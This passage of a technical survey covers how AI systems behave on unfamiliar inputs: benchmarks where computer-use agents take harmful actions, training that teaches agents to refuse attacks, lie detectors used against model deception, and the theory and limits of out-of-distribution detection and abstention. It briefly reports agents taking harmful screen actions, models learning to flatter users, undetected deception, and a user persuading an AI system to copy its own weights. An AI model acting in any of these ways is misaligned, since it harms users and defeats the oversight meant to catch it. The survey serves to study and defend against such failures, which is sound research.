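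Agents that operate a computer through its screen have a similar weakness. *SEAM* (2026) gave them tasks in which only the screen showed that an action would be harmful. The general models took the harmful action in 70.9% to 91.6% of cases without a reasoning step, and in 17.5% to 51.9% with one. They also completed more than 90% of matching harmless tasks, so they were capable of the work. Adding one sentence describing the hazard to the user's instruction cut the rate of harmful actions to between 1.1% and 22.0%. The screens were identical, so the models could recognise a hazard when the user described it but often failed to infer it from the screen. The added sentence hardly helped two agents built specially for computer use, which still took the harmful action in 71.6% and 50.7% of cases.

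*Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?* (2026) suggests that agents fail to stay safe on new tasks partly because safety itself is hard to generalize. It compared agents that learned to imitate a safe teacher with agents that imitated one that ignored safety. Both did about equally well on the training tasks, but imitating the safe teacher was considerably harder on new tasks. What counts as safe can depend on the task in complicated ways. For instance, deleting old files is part of tidying a laptop, but the same commands could destroy evidence during an audit.

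Some alignment researchers give a broader reason to expect skill to carry over better than good behaviour. An agent that makes arithmetic mistakes will eventually get totals that disagree or code that crashes, and can use these errors to correct itself. If it has learned to flatter people while helping them, no such error will reveal the problem, because flattery is a fault only by human judgement. This argument is plausible, but it doesn't predict how large the difference should be.

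### Good behaviour beyond its training data

Safety training sometimes carries over to settings it didn't cover. *Before Retrieval Begins* also describes models fine-tuned on 80 harmful requests with written refusals and 80 harmless ones with ordinary answers. None of these examples included tool calls. On 296 harmful behaviours that were not in the training data, the rate of harmful tool calls fell by 61.5 percentage points in Mistral-Nemo-12B and 54.8 in Hermes-3, but only 19.6 in Llama-3.1-8B. A fourth model also made fewer harmful calls, but it became less willing to make harmless ones. This was a pilot with one training run per model.

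A few examples of the right kind can have a large effect, as they did in CoinRun. In *Beyond Task Completion* (2026), a computer-use agent avoided 66.3% of attacks after training on a mixture that included 81 examples of explicit refusal. Without them, the agent was trained on how to finish tasks but had no examples of when to stop, and it avoided only 13.0%.

Good behaviour can also survive later training for other purposes. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) trained agents first to be safe and then to be helpful. After the second stage, 84% of the safety gains remained, which was more than expected. This result does not show that the agents would behave reliably in new situations.

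In June 2026, FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, reported encouraging results for using lie detectors to oversee preference learning, which trains a model towards the answers that judges prefer. Across Llama and Qwen models, undetected deception fell as model size increased, and the method no longer needed trusted labellers. Both results held as long as the detector's training data covered the distribution used for fine-tuning. Developers can check that condition before release, while they control the prompts, but users choose the prompts afterwards.

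## Can a system detect that an input is far from its training data?

A system that behaves badly in unfamiliar situations could still be safe to use if a detector flagged those situations and the system then declined to answer or handed the case to a person. Distance from the training data would then trigger a refusal, even though it doesn't bound the system's behaviour. The detector scores how familiar an input looks and rejects it if the score is below a threshold. Developers usually set the threshold so that the detector accepts 95% of familiar inputs, which they can check because they have plenty of them.

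### Four ways to score an input

The simplest detection score is the network's confidence in its top class. It needs no extra computation, but Hein and colleagues proved that a ReLU network's confidence can approach 1 far from the training data.

The Mahalanobis score uses feature distance. Engineers run the training inputs through the network, take the features φ(x) from the last layer before the logits, and average them within each class c to get a centre μ_c. They also compute a covariance matrix Σ, which records how widely the features spread around their class centres in each direction. The squared distance from a new input x to class c is

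d_c(x) = (φ(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (φ(x) − μ_c),

and the input's score is minus the smallest of these distances. Because of the factor Σ⁻¹, a step counts for more in a direction where the training features hardly vary.

Suppose a network has two features, with cats centred on (0, 0) and trucks on (10, 0). In both classes the first feature has a standard deviation of 2, the second has one of 0.5, and the two are uncorrelated. The squared distance is the squared difference in the first feature divided by 4, plus the squared difference in the second divided by 0.25. An input with features (3, 0) has a squared distance of 9/4 = 2.25 from the cats and 49/4 = 12.25 from the trucks. An input with features (0, 2) has a squared distance of 4/0.25 = 16 from the cats and 41 from the trucks. The detector uses the smaller value for each input, which is 2.25 for the first and 16 for the second. If each class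 follows a bell curve, about 95% of familiar inputs have a squared distance below 5.99. With that cutoff, the detector accepts the first input and rejects the second, even though the second is closer to the cats in Euclidean distance.

The bell-curve assumption can fail. If the features of a class formed a ring around an empty centre, an input at the centre would have a Mahalanobis distance of zero without resembling any training example. A nearest-neighbour score avoids this problem by using the distance from the input's features to the k-th nearest training features. Using the k-th neighbour instead of the first prevents a single odd training example from making every input near it look familiar. *COMBOOD* (Rajasekaran, Sajol and colleagues, 2026) reports that Mahalanobis distance works well on far inputs but poorly on near ones, and that adding a nearest-neighbour score improved the results.

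The last common score is the probability density p(x) of a whole image. Engineers train a generative model to estimate this density and reject any image whose density is low. This method doesn't need a classifier.

### Misses per thousand

*MahaVar* (Kim and Yoon, 2026) compares 17 scores for detecting unfamiliar images, using networks trained on ImageNet. The unfamiliar images come from two near collections, with photographs of things outside ImageNet's 1,000 classes, and three far ones, including nature photographs and textures. The table shows some of the results, averaged over three network designs and the collections in each group. "Missed" is the share of unfamiliar images that the detector accepts when it is set to accept 95% of familiar ones.

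| Score | Near: AUROC | Near: missed | Far: AUROC | Far: missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 0.5 | 95% | 0.5 | 95% |
| Top confidence | 0.748 | 78.4% | 0.847 | 58.4% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.712 | 79.4% | 0.862 | 51.8% |
| k-th nearest neighbour | 0.737 | 82.3% | 0.898 | 50.3% |
| Mahalanobis++ | 0.785 | 70.2% | 0.939 | 32.2% |
| MahaVar | 0.800 | 67.5% | 0.944 | 29.6% |

Mahalanobis++ divides each feature vector by its length before computing the distance. Kim and Yoon's score, MahaVar, also uses the variance of an input's distances to all the class centres. A familiar image is usually close to one class centre and far from the rest, so its distances vary more than those of an unfamiliar image, which tends to be fairly far from every centre.

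MahaVar lets through about 675 of every 1,000 near images and about 296 of every 1,000 far images. Its threshold is set to accept 95% of familiar images, so it also rejects 50 of every 1,000 of those. Misses range from 161 per 1,000 on the nature photographs to 759 on the harder of the two near collections. The miss rate can be this high despite an AUROC of 0.80 because AUROC averages over all thresholds, while accepting 95% of familiar images requires a lenient one. Kim and Yoon also tuned the weight of the variance term on validation images from one of the far collections, an advantage that a developer facing unknown inputs wouldn't have.

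A score that works well on one network can fail on another. SCALE and ASH-S, two scores that reshape a network's internal values, did best on the ResNet-50 network. On Swin-B, a transformer, ASH-S had an average AUROC of 0.232, so it usually rated unfamiliar images as more familiar than familiar ones. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2025) found that the best scores also change with the severity of the shift. On convolutional networks, scores based on the margin did best on inputs near the training data, while scores based on the geometry of the features became more competitive on farther ones.

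### An oracle that still fails

Li, Lu and colleagues argue that better scores can't solve the problem, because training a classifier doesn't require it to learn what separates its own classes from everything else. To test this, they took four networks trained on ImageNet. For each network and each unfamiliar collection, they trained a linear classifier to tell familiar from unfamiliar images using the network's features. They then tested this "oracle", which had information no real detector could have, on new images from the same two sources.

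On the harder collections, the oracle still couldn't fully separate the two kinds of image. Its performance improved only slowly with network size. Even with the largest network, a vision transformer pre-trained on internet-scale data, its AUROC was more than 5 percentage points short of perfect on ImageNet-OOD, a collection of images from classes outside the usual 1,000. Li, Lu and colleagues call this error irreducible for any method based on the features. But the experiment shows this only for linear rules applied to the last layer, so a curved boundary or features from earlier layers might do better.

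Real detectors perform much worse than the oracle, and irrelevant features cause much of the gap. Suppose a network has 500 independent features, each with a standard deviation of 1, and an unfamiliar input is shifted by five standard deviations in only one of them. The squared distances of familiar inputs from the training mean average 500 and typically vary by about 32. The shift adds about 25, which is hard to distinguish from that variation. If a detector used only the shifted feature, the squared distance would be about 26 for the unfamiliar input and about 1 for a typical familiar one.

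Li, Lu and colleagues measured how much irrelevant features impair detection by selecting features with the help of the unfamiliar images the detector was meant to identify. They combined the features of familiar and unfamiliar images, found the directions in which these varied most, and kept whichever number of directions (32, 64, 128 or 256) gave the Mahalanobis score its highest AUROC. This raised the AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. A developer couldn't make that choice in advance, because the useful directions depend on which unfamiliar inputs the system receives. The 32 directions chosen for ImageNet-OOD improved detection on that collection but worsened it on textures and nature photographs.

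A network can classify familiar inputs accurately and still fail to detect unfamiliar ones. A network trained on airplanes, cats and trucks had 95% accuracy on those three classes, but its features gave an AUROC of only 0.537 for detecting dogs. Confidence scores can also fail. When Li, Lu and colleagues trained a small network on cars and trucks, its confidence on dogs was about as high as on trucks. Low confidence can also be a false alarm, because a network may have low confidence on a familiar photograph that contains several objects it could name.

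Several common ways to detect unfamiliar inputs depend on guessing which ones will arrive. One adds an extra class for "anything else" and trains the network on examples of it. Li, Lu and colleagues trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as the extra class. It then recognised bottles and cans as unfamiliar, but not hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines than like cups. Another method, outlier exposure, trains the network to make low-confidence predictions on a collection of outside images. It improved detection of most new classes, but it lowered accuracy by more than 10% on altered or differently sourced images of the familiar classes, which the network should still have classified correctly.

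Estimating uncertainty about the network's weights doesn't solve the problem either. One way to do this is to train an ensemble of networks and measure how much they disagree. More familiar data narrows the range of plausible weights, so the networks disagree less, even though there are just as many unfamiliar things in the world. When Li, Lu and colleagues tested another way to estimate this uncertainty, detection got worse as the training set grew.

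### Keeping different inputs apart

Feature collapse occurs when a network maps visibly different inputs to nearly the same features, as it did with cats and dogs. No score computed from those features can then distinguish the inputs. Several designs are meant to prevent collapse during training. The best known is SNGP (spectral-normalised neural Gaussian process), which Jeremiah Liu and colleagues introduced in 2020.

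SNGP uses residual blocks, each of which adds a correction g(x) to its input x, and limits the Lipschitz constant of every correction to some c below 1. If two inputs to a block are d apart, their corrections differ by at most c·d, so the outputs are between (1 − c)·d and (1 + c)·d apart. After L blocks, the distance is at least (1 − c)^L·d, so different inputs can't end up with identical features. SNGP then replaces the last layer with an approximate Gaussian process, whose uncertainty grows as an input's features move away from those of the training examples. DUQ penalises a network whose output changes too little or too much when the input changes, and measures the distance from each input's features to a learned centre for each class.

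The guarantee against collapse is weak in a deep network. With c = 0.5 and ten blocks, two inputs may end up anywhere from 0.001 to 58 times their original distance apart. The guarantee also can't hold for every pair of images once the network compresses 3,072 pixel values into, say, 512 features, because any continuous function that does this must map some different images to the same features. And because the guarantee preserves input distance, it shares the faults of input distance, such as keeping a striped row far from its shifted copy.

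Collapse within a class, where the class's features cluster tightly, has had mixed effects on detection. In *Don't Collapse Your Features*, Ray (2026) added a penalty that pulled the features of each CIFAR-10 class towards the class centre. Classification accuracy improved, but the average AUROC for detecting unfamiliar images fell from 0.9483 to 0.9366. The drop is small, and the detector had trained on 5,000 house-number images from one of its three test collections. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier cite an experiment by Harun and colleagues in which tighter classes improved detection. Kim and Yoon's theory also relies on familiar inputs forming tight, well-separated clusters. Tight clusters help detect unfamiliar inputs that land between them, but not those that land inside one, such as a dog that a network trained without dogs places among the cats.

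### Likelier than the training images

The likelihood a generative model assigns to an input can be a poor guide to whether the input is far from the training data, even though the model learns the training distribution itself and not just the differences between its classes. In 2018, Nalisnick and colleagues trained generative models on CIFAR-10's photographs of animals and vehicles. The models gave higher likelihoods to images of house numbers than to the kind of photographs they had trained on.

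*Resultant* (2024) describes an analysis that splits the average likelihood into two terms. If q is the distribution of the test images and p is the model's, then

average of log p(x) = −KL(q‖p) − H(q).

Here KL(q‖p) measures how much the distribution of test images, q, differs from the model's distribution, p, and the entropy H(q) measures how varied the test images are. Suppose the familiar images have an entropy of 10 and the model fits them perfectly, so the KL term is 0 and their average log-likelihood is −10. Unfamiliar images with an entropy of 3 and a KL term of 4 have a higher average, −7. A model can therefore assign simple, uniform images a higher likelihood than the training images, even if it fits the training images perfectly.

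The same thing can happen with a single image. In a bell-curve distribution over 3,072 independent coordinates, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, nearly every random draw is about √3,072, or 55, from the origin. Yet the density at the origin is about 10⁶⁶⁷ times as high as at a typical point. If the origin represents a plain grey picture, the model gives that picture a far higher density than any typical one, but would almost never generate anything close to it, because the region around the origin has so little volume that it contains almost no probability.

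A detector could instead reject points whose distance from the origin is unusual. This would catch the grey picture, but Li, Lu and colleagues point out that the choice of what to measure is arbitrary. A test based on the average of the coordinates would classify the grey picture as typical.

Li, Lu and colleagues also show that a model that fits the familiar data better can be worse at detecting unfamiliar inputs. Suppose familiar and unfamiliar inputs follow bell curves centred on 0 and 2 respectively, both with standard deviation 1. A model centred on 0 fits the familiar data exactly, but it gives low likelihoods on both sides, although the unfamiliar inputs are mostly on the right. Its AUROC is 0.855. Moving the model's centre far to the left ruins the fit but makes likelihood fall steadily from left to right, which raises the AUROC to 0.921. In their experiment with ImageNet features,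 a density model's detection of unfamiliar classes improved throughout as they gradually worsened its fit.

Detection also depends on what the model learns. A modern image generator trained on ImageNet did reasonably well at detecting nature photographs as unfamiliar but failed badly on textures. It could often reconstruct textures accurately from noisy versions without having been trained on them. *Bayesian Variational Autoencoders for Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2019) attributes such failures to the ambiguity that also affects classifiers, since many density models fit the same training data and may disagree elsewhere. Likelihood can still be useful as part of a more elaborate score. *Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection on Deep Probabilistic Generative Models* (Choi, Yoon and colleagues, 2021) reports strong results with a ratio of likelihoods computed from a single model.

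### What familiar data can teach

*On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) examines whether any algorithm could detect unfamiliar inputs after training only on familiar ones. It extends impossibility results the group first published in 2022. The paper defines detection as learnable if some algorithm approaches the lowest achievable error as its training set grows, at a rate that holds for every pair of familiar and unfamiliar distributions under consideration.

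Detection isn't learnable if familiar and unfamiliar inputs can come from any pair of distributions, because the two distributions may overlap. Suppose the same blurred photograph could come from either distribution. The best rule accepts it if unfamiliar inputs are rare and rejects it if they are common, but the training data contain no unfamiliar inputs, so a system can't learn from them how common such inputs are.

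*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) shows that detection can fail even when familiar and unfamiliar inputs never overlap. If familiar inputs can be any number between 0 and 1 except one, and unfamiliar inputs are always that missing number, no finite sample of familiar inputs reveals which number is missing. When a share α of all inputs is unfamiliar, no learning rule can guarantee an expected error below α(1 − α) for every pair of non-overlapping distributions. With α = 0.1, this limit is 0.09, barely better than the error of 0.1 from accepting every input as familiar.

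Fang and colleagues prove that, for ordinary fully connected networks, detecting unfamiliar inputs that don't overlap with familiar ones is learnable only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images of a fixed size meet this condition, though the number is huge, about 10⁷³⁹⁸ for images of CIFAR-10's size. But in the simplest version of the problem, with a single familiar class, the network must also be able to represent nearly every way of dividing those images into familiar and unfamiliar.

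Detection is much more feasible when a known gap separates familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones. Suppose every unfamiliar input is more than 0.2 from every familiar one. A detector that accepts an input only if it lies within 0.2 of a training example will then never accept an unfamiliar input. It will wrongly reject familiar inputs from regions that the training set misses, but Garov and Chaudhuri prove that these false alarms become rare as the training set grows. If the familiar inputs also fit within a region of known size, one can calculate in advance how many examples are enough.

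This proves that distance from the training data can reliably trigger a refusal. The proof requires knowing the size of the gap between familiar and unfamiliar inputs, measured in the detector's distance, and finitely many familiar examples can't establish that. The number of examples needed may also be enormous, because the number of small balls needed to cover a region grows exponentially, just as the number of certificates does. Garov and Chaudhuri show that a limit on how abruptly the probability density can change may replace the gap, since it prevents unfamiliar inputs from clustering very close to familiar ones.

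### Shifts that leave the score unchanged

A detector's score reduces an image to one number, so many images share each value. Zhang and colleagues proved in 2021 that for almost any score there are shifts it can't detect. For example, suppose the score is the length of an image's feature vector, and the vectors of familiar images point in all directions. If the vectors of new images have the same spread of lengths but all point upwards, the detector flags the new images exactly as often as familiar ones. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Jaziri, Rogmann and colleagues, 2026) builds on this theorem to prove that there are always at least two different undetectable shifts, which the score also can't tell apart from each other.

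One response is to use many statistics, collected while an image generator removes noise from the input. This reduces the number of undetectable shifts, but the same argument applies to any fixed list of statistics that can take the same values for different images. The shifts in the theorem's proof only change how often familiar kinds of input occur, so the theorem doesn't rule out a score that detects every input the training distribution could never produce.

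### One stream, two explanations

Even a good score needs a threshold, and a threshold can go out of date. In *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Balachandran (2026) used training data to set thresholds that would reject 10% of familiar inputs, across 96 combinations of networks and data. The thresholds rejected 19.4% of new familiar inputs, because those inputs had drifted slightly from the training data.

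A developer could adjust the threshold using the inputs that arrive after release, but nobody has labelled them. Balachandran proves that the lack of labels limits every such method, using two situations that produce identical streams of scores. Suppose that 145 of every 1,000 incoming inputs have scores as strange as the strangest 10% of the training data. In the first situation, all 1,000 inputs are familiar and drift causes the excess. In the second, there is no drift, but only 950 inputs are familiar. The usual 10% of these, or 95, have scores this strange, and the other 50 strange inputs are unfamiliar ones whose scores are spread in the same way.

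To keep false alarms down to 10% in the first situation, a method may flag at most 100 of the 145 strange inputs. It can't distinguish the two situations, so it flags the same number in the second and catches at most 100/145, or 69%, of the unfamiliar inputs. In general, if the permitted false-alarm rate is α and a share π of inputs may be unfamiliar, the highest detection rate it can guarantee is

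α / (π + α(1 − π)).

A few labels from the new stream could show which explanation was right. The ceiling also describes the worst case, in which unfamiliar inputs get the same scores as the strangest familiar ones. Inputs far from the training data often get much stranger scores, so a method can catch more of them than the ceiling suggests. In Balachandran's tests on drifted data, a method without labels kept false alarms to 4.2% on average, and its median detection rate was about two-thirds that of a threshold set with labels.

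Detectors that keep learning after release can get worse at recognising unfamiliar inputs. Some store the inputs they classify as unfamiliar and compare later inputs with them. In streams where unfamiliar inputs were uncommon and arrived in bursts, more than 90% of the stored inputs were actually familiar, and average AUROC was 0.163 lower than for the same detector without updates. Balachandran prevented this by checking each input against a fixed set of familiar examples before storing it.

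### Attacks on the detector

Just as an attacker can search for inputs that the classifier gets wrong, they can search for unfamiliar inputs that the detector accepts, such as Hein and colleagues' altered noise. *Evaluating Out-of-Distribution Detectors Through Adversarial Generation of Outliers* (2022) compared many detectors and concluded that a detector is very unlikely to withstand small changes to every pixel unless it was trained on such attacks. In Balachandran's analysis, an attacker who knows exactly how the detector works can't raise its guaranteed false-alarm rate but can reduce the share of unfamiliar inputs it catches.

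Certified detectors rely on a proof instead of a failed search for an attack. Some pass ranges of pixel values through the network to calculate an upper limit on its confidence for any image within a small distance of a given one. If that limit is below the detector's threshold, no change within that distance will make the detector accept the image. A nearest-neighbour detector can give a similar guarantee. If its features come from a network with a Lipschitz constant of 1, and an image's feature distance exceeds the rejection threshold by 0.3, an attacker must change the image by at least 0.3 to get it accepted.

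Both guarantee that a rejection is stable. They apply only to unfamiliar images that the detector already rejects, so they do not protect against a dog whose features match those of a cat.

### Detection in practice

Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that detectors work better in practice than the impossibility theorems imply because real data and benchmarks have convenient properties, such as gaps between familiar and unfamiliar inputs. Benchmark figures support this for far inputs, of which MahaVar detects about 70% without requiring the network to be retrained. Larger networks also help. In tests by Li, Lu and colleagues, one of the simplest scores, the highest logit, missed 80.4% of ImageNet-OOD images on a ResNet-50 but only 44.8% on their largest transformer. Some of that gain may come from pre-training on images of the supposedly unfamiliar classes, though this is still a good way for a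 developer to make a system safer.

Developers may also be able to choose a suitable score in advance. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier used eight measurements of a network's feature geometry to predict a shortlist of scores that would work well, without any unfamiliar inputs for that network. When they fitted their predictor on one architecture and applied it to another, it reduced the average shortfall from the best score by 55% to 80%, compared with always using the strongest single score. But they judged each shortlist by its best member, so a developer would still have to choose from the list.

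Whether a detector is accurate enough depends on how common unfamiliar inputs are and the consequences of rejecting an input. Suppose 10% of a million inputs are far from the training data. A detector that catches 70% of these and rejects 5% of familiar inputs would reject 115,000 inputs, 70,000 of them correctly. If only one input in a thousand were far from the training data, it would reject 50,650, 700 of them correctly. A hospital might accept having a radiologist review every rejected scan, but an assistant that refused one ordinary request in 20 would annoy its users.

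A system shouldn't always reject an input that differs from its training data. Li, Lu and colleagues point out that if a scan comes from a different hospital's machine, people would often rather the network interpret it correctly than flag it as different. They also tested a language network that judged with 96.3% accuracy whether one sentence followed from another. When it was given sentence pairs based on image captions, its confidence score failed to flag 95.6% of them as different, no better than guessing. But the network may have answered many of those pairs correctly, since the task was the same.

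Detection is most useful when developers can predict the unfamiliar inputs. If a camera sometimes sends blank or corrupted frames, they can collect examples of these frames, choose a score that separates them from normal ones, and measure how many it misses. Developers would find it much harder to prepare for Herd's case, in which a user persuades an AI system to copy its own weights, because a score based on vocabulary, length and tone would not flag that conversation.

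## What can be guaranteed when the distribution changes or the system may abstain?

Developers often have a large batch of unlabelled new inputs, which a score for single inputs doesn't use. For instance, a company that buys a spam filter trained on other people's email can collect thousands of its own messages before anyone sorts them. It can then measure the distance between the new and training distributions, and a theorem uses that distance to bound the filter's error rate on the new email.

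Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved this limit for classifiers from a fixed class, such as all networks of one architecture:

new error ≤ old error + ½ · distance + λ.

The old and new errors are a classifier's error rates on the training distribution and on the new one. λ is the lowest sum of these two errors that any single classifier in the class could reach. The distance also depends on the class. For each pair of classifiers in the class, the share of inputs on which they disagree can differ between the two distributions, and the distance is twice the largest such difference.

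Suppose the old error is 0.02, half the distance is 0.10 and λ is 0.01. The new error is at most 0.02 + 0.10 + 0.01 = 0.13. To see why, suppose the best joint classifier is wrong on 0.4% of old inputs and 0.6% of new ones. The trained classifier can disagree with it only where one of the two is wrong, so they disagree on at most 2.4% of old inputs. Their disagreement can be at most 10 percentage points higher on new inputs, or 12.4%. The joint classifier is wrong on 0.6% of new inputs, so the trained one is wrong on at most 13%.

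Estimating the distance takes no labels, because it concerns only where classifiers disagree with each other. In practice, developers train another classifier to tell old inputs from new ones, as Kang and colleagues did, and the better it does, the larger the distance. The estimate has an error of its own, which the theorem limits to

4 · √((2D·ln(2m) + ln(2/δ)) / m),

where m is the number of unlabelled inputs from each distribution, 1 − δ is the confidence level, and D is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs to which the class can give every possible pattern of labels. With a million inputs from each distribution, a VC dimension of 1,000 and 95% confidence, this adds 0.68 to the bound. Large neural networks have far higher VC dimensions, so for them this version of the bound is rarely useful as a number.

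### Ballots that look the same

Stavropoulos (2026) points out in *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift* that λ generally cannot be estimated without labels from the new distribution. For example, suppose a network reads photographs of ballots, and this year a mark in the box means "yes" and an empty box means "no". Next year the authorities reword the question on a separate sheet, so the meanings are reversed. If voters mark the same share of boxes in both years, the photographs have the same distribution and the distance is zero, but a network that read every ballot correctly this year will misread every ballot next year.

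The bound still holds, because λ is 1. Any classifier gets wrong next year the same share of ballots it gets right this year, so its two error rates add up to 1. The limit on the new error is therefore 0 + 0 + 1 = 1, which is useless because no error rate can exceed 1. The authorities could not have discovered the problem from any number of unlabelled photographs.

*Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) proved that a small λ is still needed when the labelling rule stays fixed, a popular assumption called covariate shift. A version of the paper's construction uses the whole numbers from 1 to 1,000. The training inputs are the odd numbers, all harmless, and the new inputs are the even numbers, all harmful, so the rule "even numbers are harmful" holds for both. The class consists of thresholds, which give one verdict below some number and the other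 verdict above it. Two thresholds disagree only on the stretch between them, and every stretch contains nearly equal shares of the odd and even numbers, so half the distance is only 0.002. Yet a classifier trained on the odd numbers will call everything harmless and be wrong on every new input.

A cleverer algorithm can't avoid this, because the learner would receive exactly the same labelled and unlabelled data if the even numbers were harmless too. Its error rates on the even numbers under the two rules add up to 1 whatever it predicts, so it is wrong on at least half of them under at least one rule. Unlike the no-free-lunch theorems, this argument doesn't rely on averaging over all possible functions. The same paper proves that a small λ isn't enough either if the distance is large.

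A common remedy is to give more weight to the training examples that most resemble the new inputs. Suppose the training inputs are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and labelled "yes", except for those between 0.7 and 0.9, which are labelled "no". The best threshold for these inputs is 0.7, with "yes" below it and "no" above. All the new inputs lie between 0.9 and 1, and the developer cannot tell from the data whether the correct answer there is still "yes" or has become "no". If it is still "yes", the threshold gets every new input wrong, and reweighting corrects the errors. If it has become "no", the threshold was already right, and reweighting makes every answer wrong.

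Although λ is unavoidable in the worst case, Stavropoulos showed that the old error need not appear in the bound. The method looks for a classifier that disagrees with each member f of the class on new inputs no more often than f errs on the training distribution, plus an allowance that is the same for every f. In the worked example, the best joint classifier errs on 0.4% of old inputs, so the chosen classifier disagrees with it on at most 0.4% of new inputs plus the allowance. Adding the joint classifier's 0.6% error on new inputs gives a new error of at most 1%, which is λ, plus the allowance. The developer can estimate the allowance without new labels but still can't check λ. If the shift accounts for 10 percentage points of the allowance, the bound is about 11% instead of 13%.

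### A test before release

Developers can also use the unlabelled batch to decide whether to use the classifier at all. In testable learning with distribution shift, the learner receives labelled training examples and unlabelled new inputs, and either accepts the new distribution and supplies a model, or rejects it. To meet the guarantee, a learner that accepts must supply a model with low error on the new distribution. The learner must also accept whenever the old and new inputs have the same distribution, which rules out a learner that rejects everything.

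*Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues, 2025) gave the first efficient methods of this kind for functions that neural networks can compute. The algorithm takes reference inputs from both distributions and describes every other input by its similarity to each of them. A candidate model is a weighted sum of these similarities. The test finds the weighted sum whose average square grows most from the old inputs to the new ones, and rejects if the growth exceeds a small limit. If no weighted sum grows much, two models that nearly agree on the old inputs must also nearly agree on the new ones. The rest of the proof is much like that of the earlier bound.

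When the learner accepts, the root-mean-square error on the new distribution is at most

best old error + λ + ε,

where the best old error is the lowest that any network in the class could reach on the training distribution, λ is the combined error as before, and ε is a tolerance that the user chooses. The theorem assumes nothing about the new inputs. In its simpler version, the training inputs must lie within a known radius, and no combination of features may be nearly always small but occasionally enormous. The labels must have a known limit in both distributions, although a weaker condition on how often they are large is enough. The networks also need bounded weights and units with a limited slope.

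For networks with one hidden layer of sigmoid units, the running time grows only as a power of the number of input coordinates and of 1/ε. For deeper networks with more general units, it includes a factor of roughly

2^(k·√k·2^(t−1)/ε),

where k is the number of units in the first hidden layer and t is the depth. If we ignore constants and logarithms, 100 units, a depth of 3 and ε = 0.1 give 2⁴⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 10¹²⁰⁴¹. The algorithm also fits its own model by a form of polynomial regression, so the guarantee doesn't cover a network that a developer has already trained by the usual methods.

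The learner would have to accept next year's ballots because they look exactly like this year's. Its guarantee would still hold, since λ is large, but the model could be wrong about every ballot. Acceptance implies accuracy only if λ is known to be small, meaning that at least one network in the class does well on both distributions.

### Rejecting some inputs and keeping the rest

Rejecting a whole batch is wasteful if only part of it differs from the training data. Goldwasser and colleagues introduced a related framework, PQ learning, in which the learner produces a classifier and a selector that accepts or rejects each input. The selector may reject only a small share of inputs from the training distribution, and only a small share of new inputs may be both accepted and misclassified.

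*Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Patel and colleagues, 2026) proves that, without assumptions about the training distribution, learning to abstain on individual inputs is computationally no harder than learning to accept or reject whole batches. When a learner rejects a batch of m inputs, its rejection reflects some difference between the training inputs and the new ones, so it can be used to guess which distribution a single input came from, with an advantage over chance of about 1/m. The algorithm combines many such guesses to divide the inputs into regions. It abstains in regions that contain mostly new inputs and uses the learner's classifier in regions where the learner accepts.

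The equivalence also implies that, even for classifiers with a single flat boundary, both tasks are at least as hard as a long-standing problem about learning logical formulas that researchers widely believe to be intractable. Efficient methods therefore need assumptions about the training distribution or another source of information.

Label noise makes abstention expensive. Chandrasekaran, Gkrinias and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift*, split λ into the best joint classifier's error on the old distribution, λ_old, and its error on the new one, λ_new. If the selector may reject a share η of old inputs, the share of new inputs that it accepts and the classifier gets wrong is at most

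λ_new + (λ_old + best old error)/η + ε.

Let λ_new, λ_old and the best old error each be 0.005. If the selector may reject 5% of old inputs, the limit is 20.5% plus ε. If it may reject 20%, the limit falls to 5.5% plus ε. If the labels have no noise, the rule stays the same, and the class contains that rule, the limit is ε. However, η limits rejections only on the training distribution, so the selector could reject every input in the new batch and still satisfy the theorem.

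### Knowing what it knows

Labels are one source of additional information. Klivans and colleagues found that their hardness result for flat boundaries no longer holds if the learner can choose inputs and ask for their labels before the new batch arrives. A learner that can keep asking for labels during use can have a much stronger guarantee, that it will never be wrong and will abstain only a limited number of times.

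Li, Littman and Walsh (2008) introduced this kind of learning in *Knows What It Knows*. The learner starts with a list of candidate rules, one of which is correct. An adversary may choose the inputs and their order, so the guarantee doesn't depend on a distribution. For each input, the learner must give a correct answer or reply "I don't know", in which case it receives the correct answer.

If the list is finite and the answers contain no noise, an elimination algorithm is enough. It keeps every rule that matches the answers so far. When all the remaining rules give the same answer to a new input, the algorithm outputs that answer. When they differ, it outputs "I don't know", receives the correct answer and removes every rule that gave a different one. Each "I don't know" removes at least one rule, and the true rule always remains, so with n candidate rules the algorithm outputs "I don't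 know" at most n − 1 times and never gives a wrong answer.

Li, Littman and Walsh give the example of a bar where one regular starts fights and another prevents them. A fight breaks out whenever the first is present without the second. With three regulars, Ann, Bob and Cat, there are six ways to assign the two roles, so the learner starts with six possible rules. When Ann and Bob come in together, the rules give different predictions, so the learner replies "I don't know". A fight breaks out, which leaves only the two rules where Cat is the peacemaker and either Ann or Bob is the troublemaker. When all three come in, both remaining rules predict no fight, so the learner predicts this too, although it has never seen this group. When Ann comes in alone, the two rules give different predictions and the learner abstains again. There is no fight, so Bob must be the troublemaker. The learner has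 abstained twice, within its limit of five, and can now predict the outcome for every group.

The learner was confident about all three regulars because the remaining rules agreed. It never measured how close that group was to an earlier one. Linear rules can agree on inputs at any distance from the known ones. If the input (1, 1, 1) gives 3 and (1, 0, 0) gives 1, every linear rule that fits must give 2 at (0, 1, 1) and 200 at (0, 100, 100). These rules still disagree at (0, 0, 1), which is much closer to the known inputs than (0, 100, 100) is. With d coordinates and no noise, a learner of linear rules needs to abstain at most d times.

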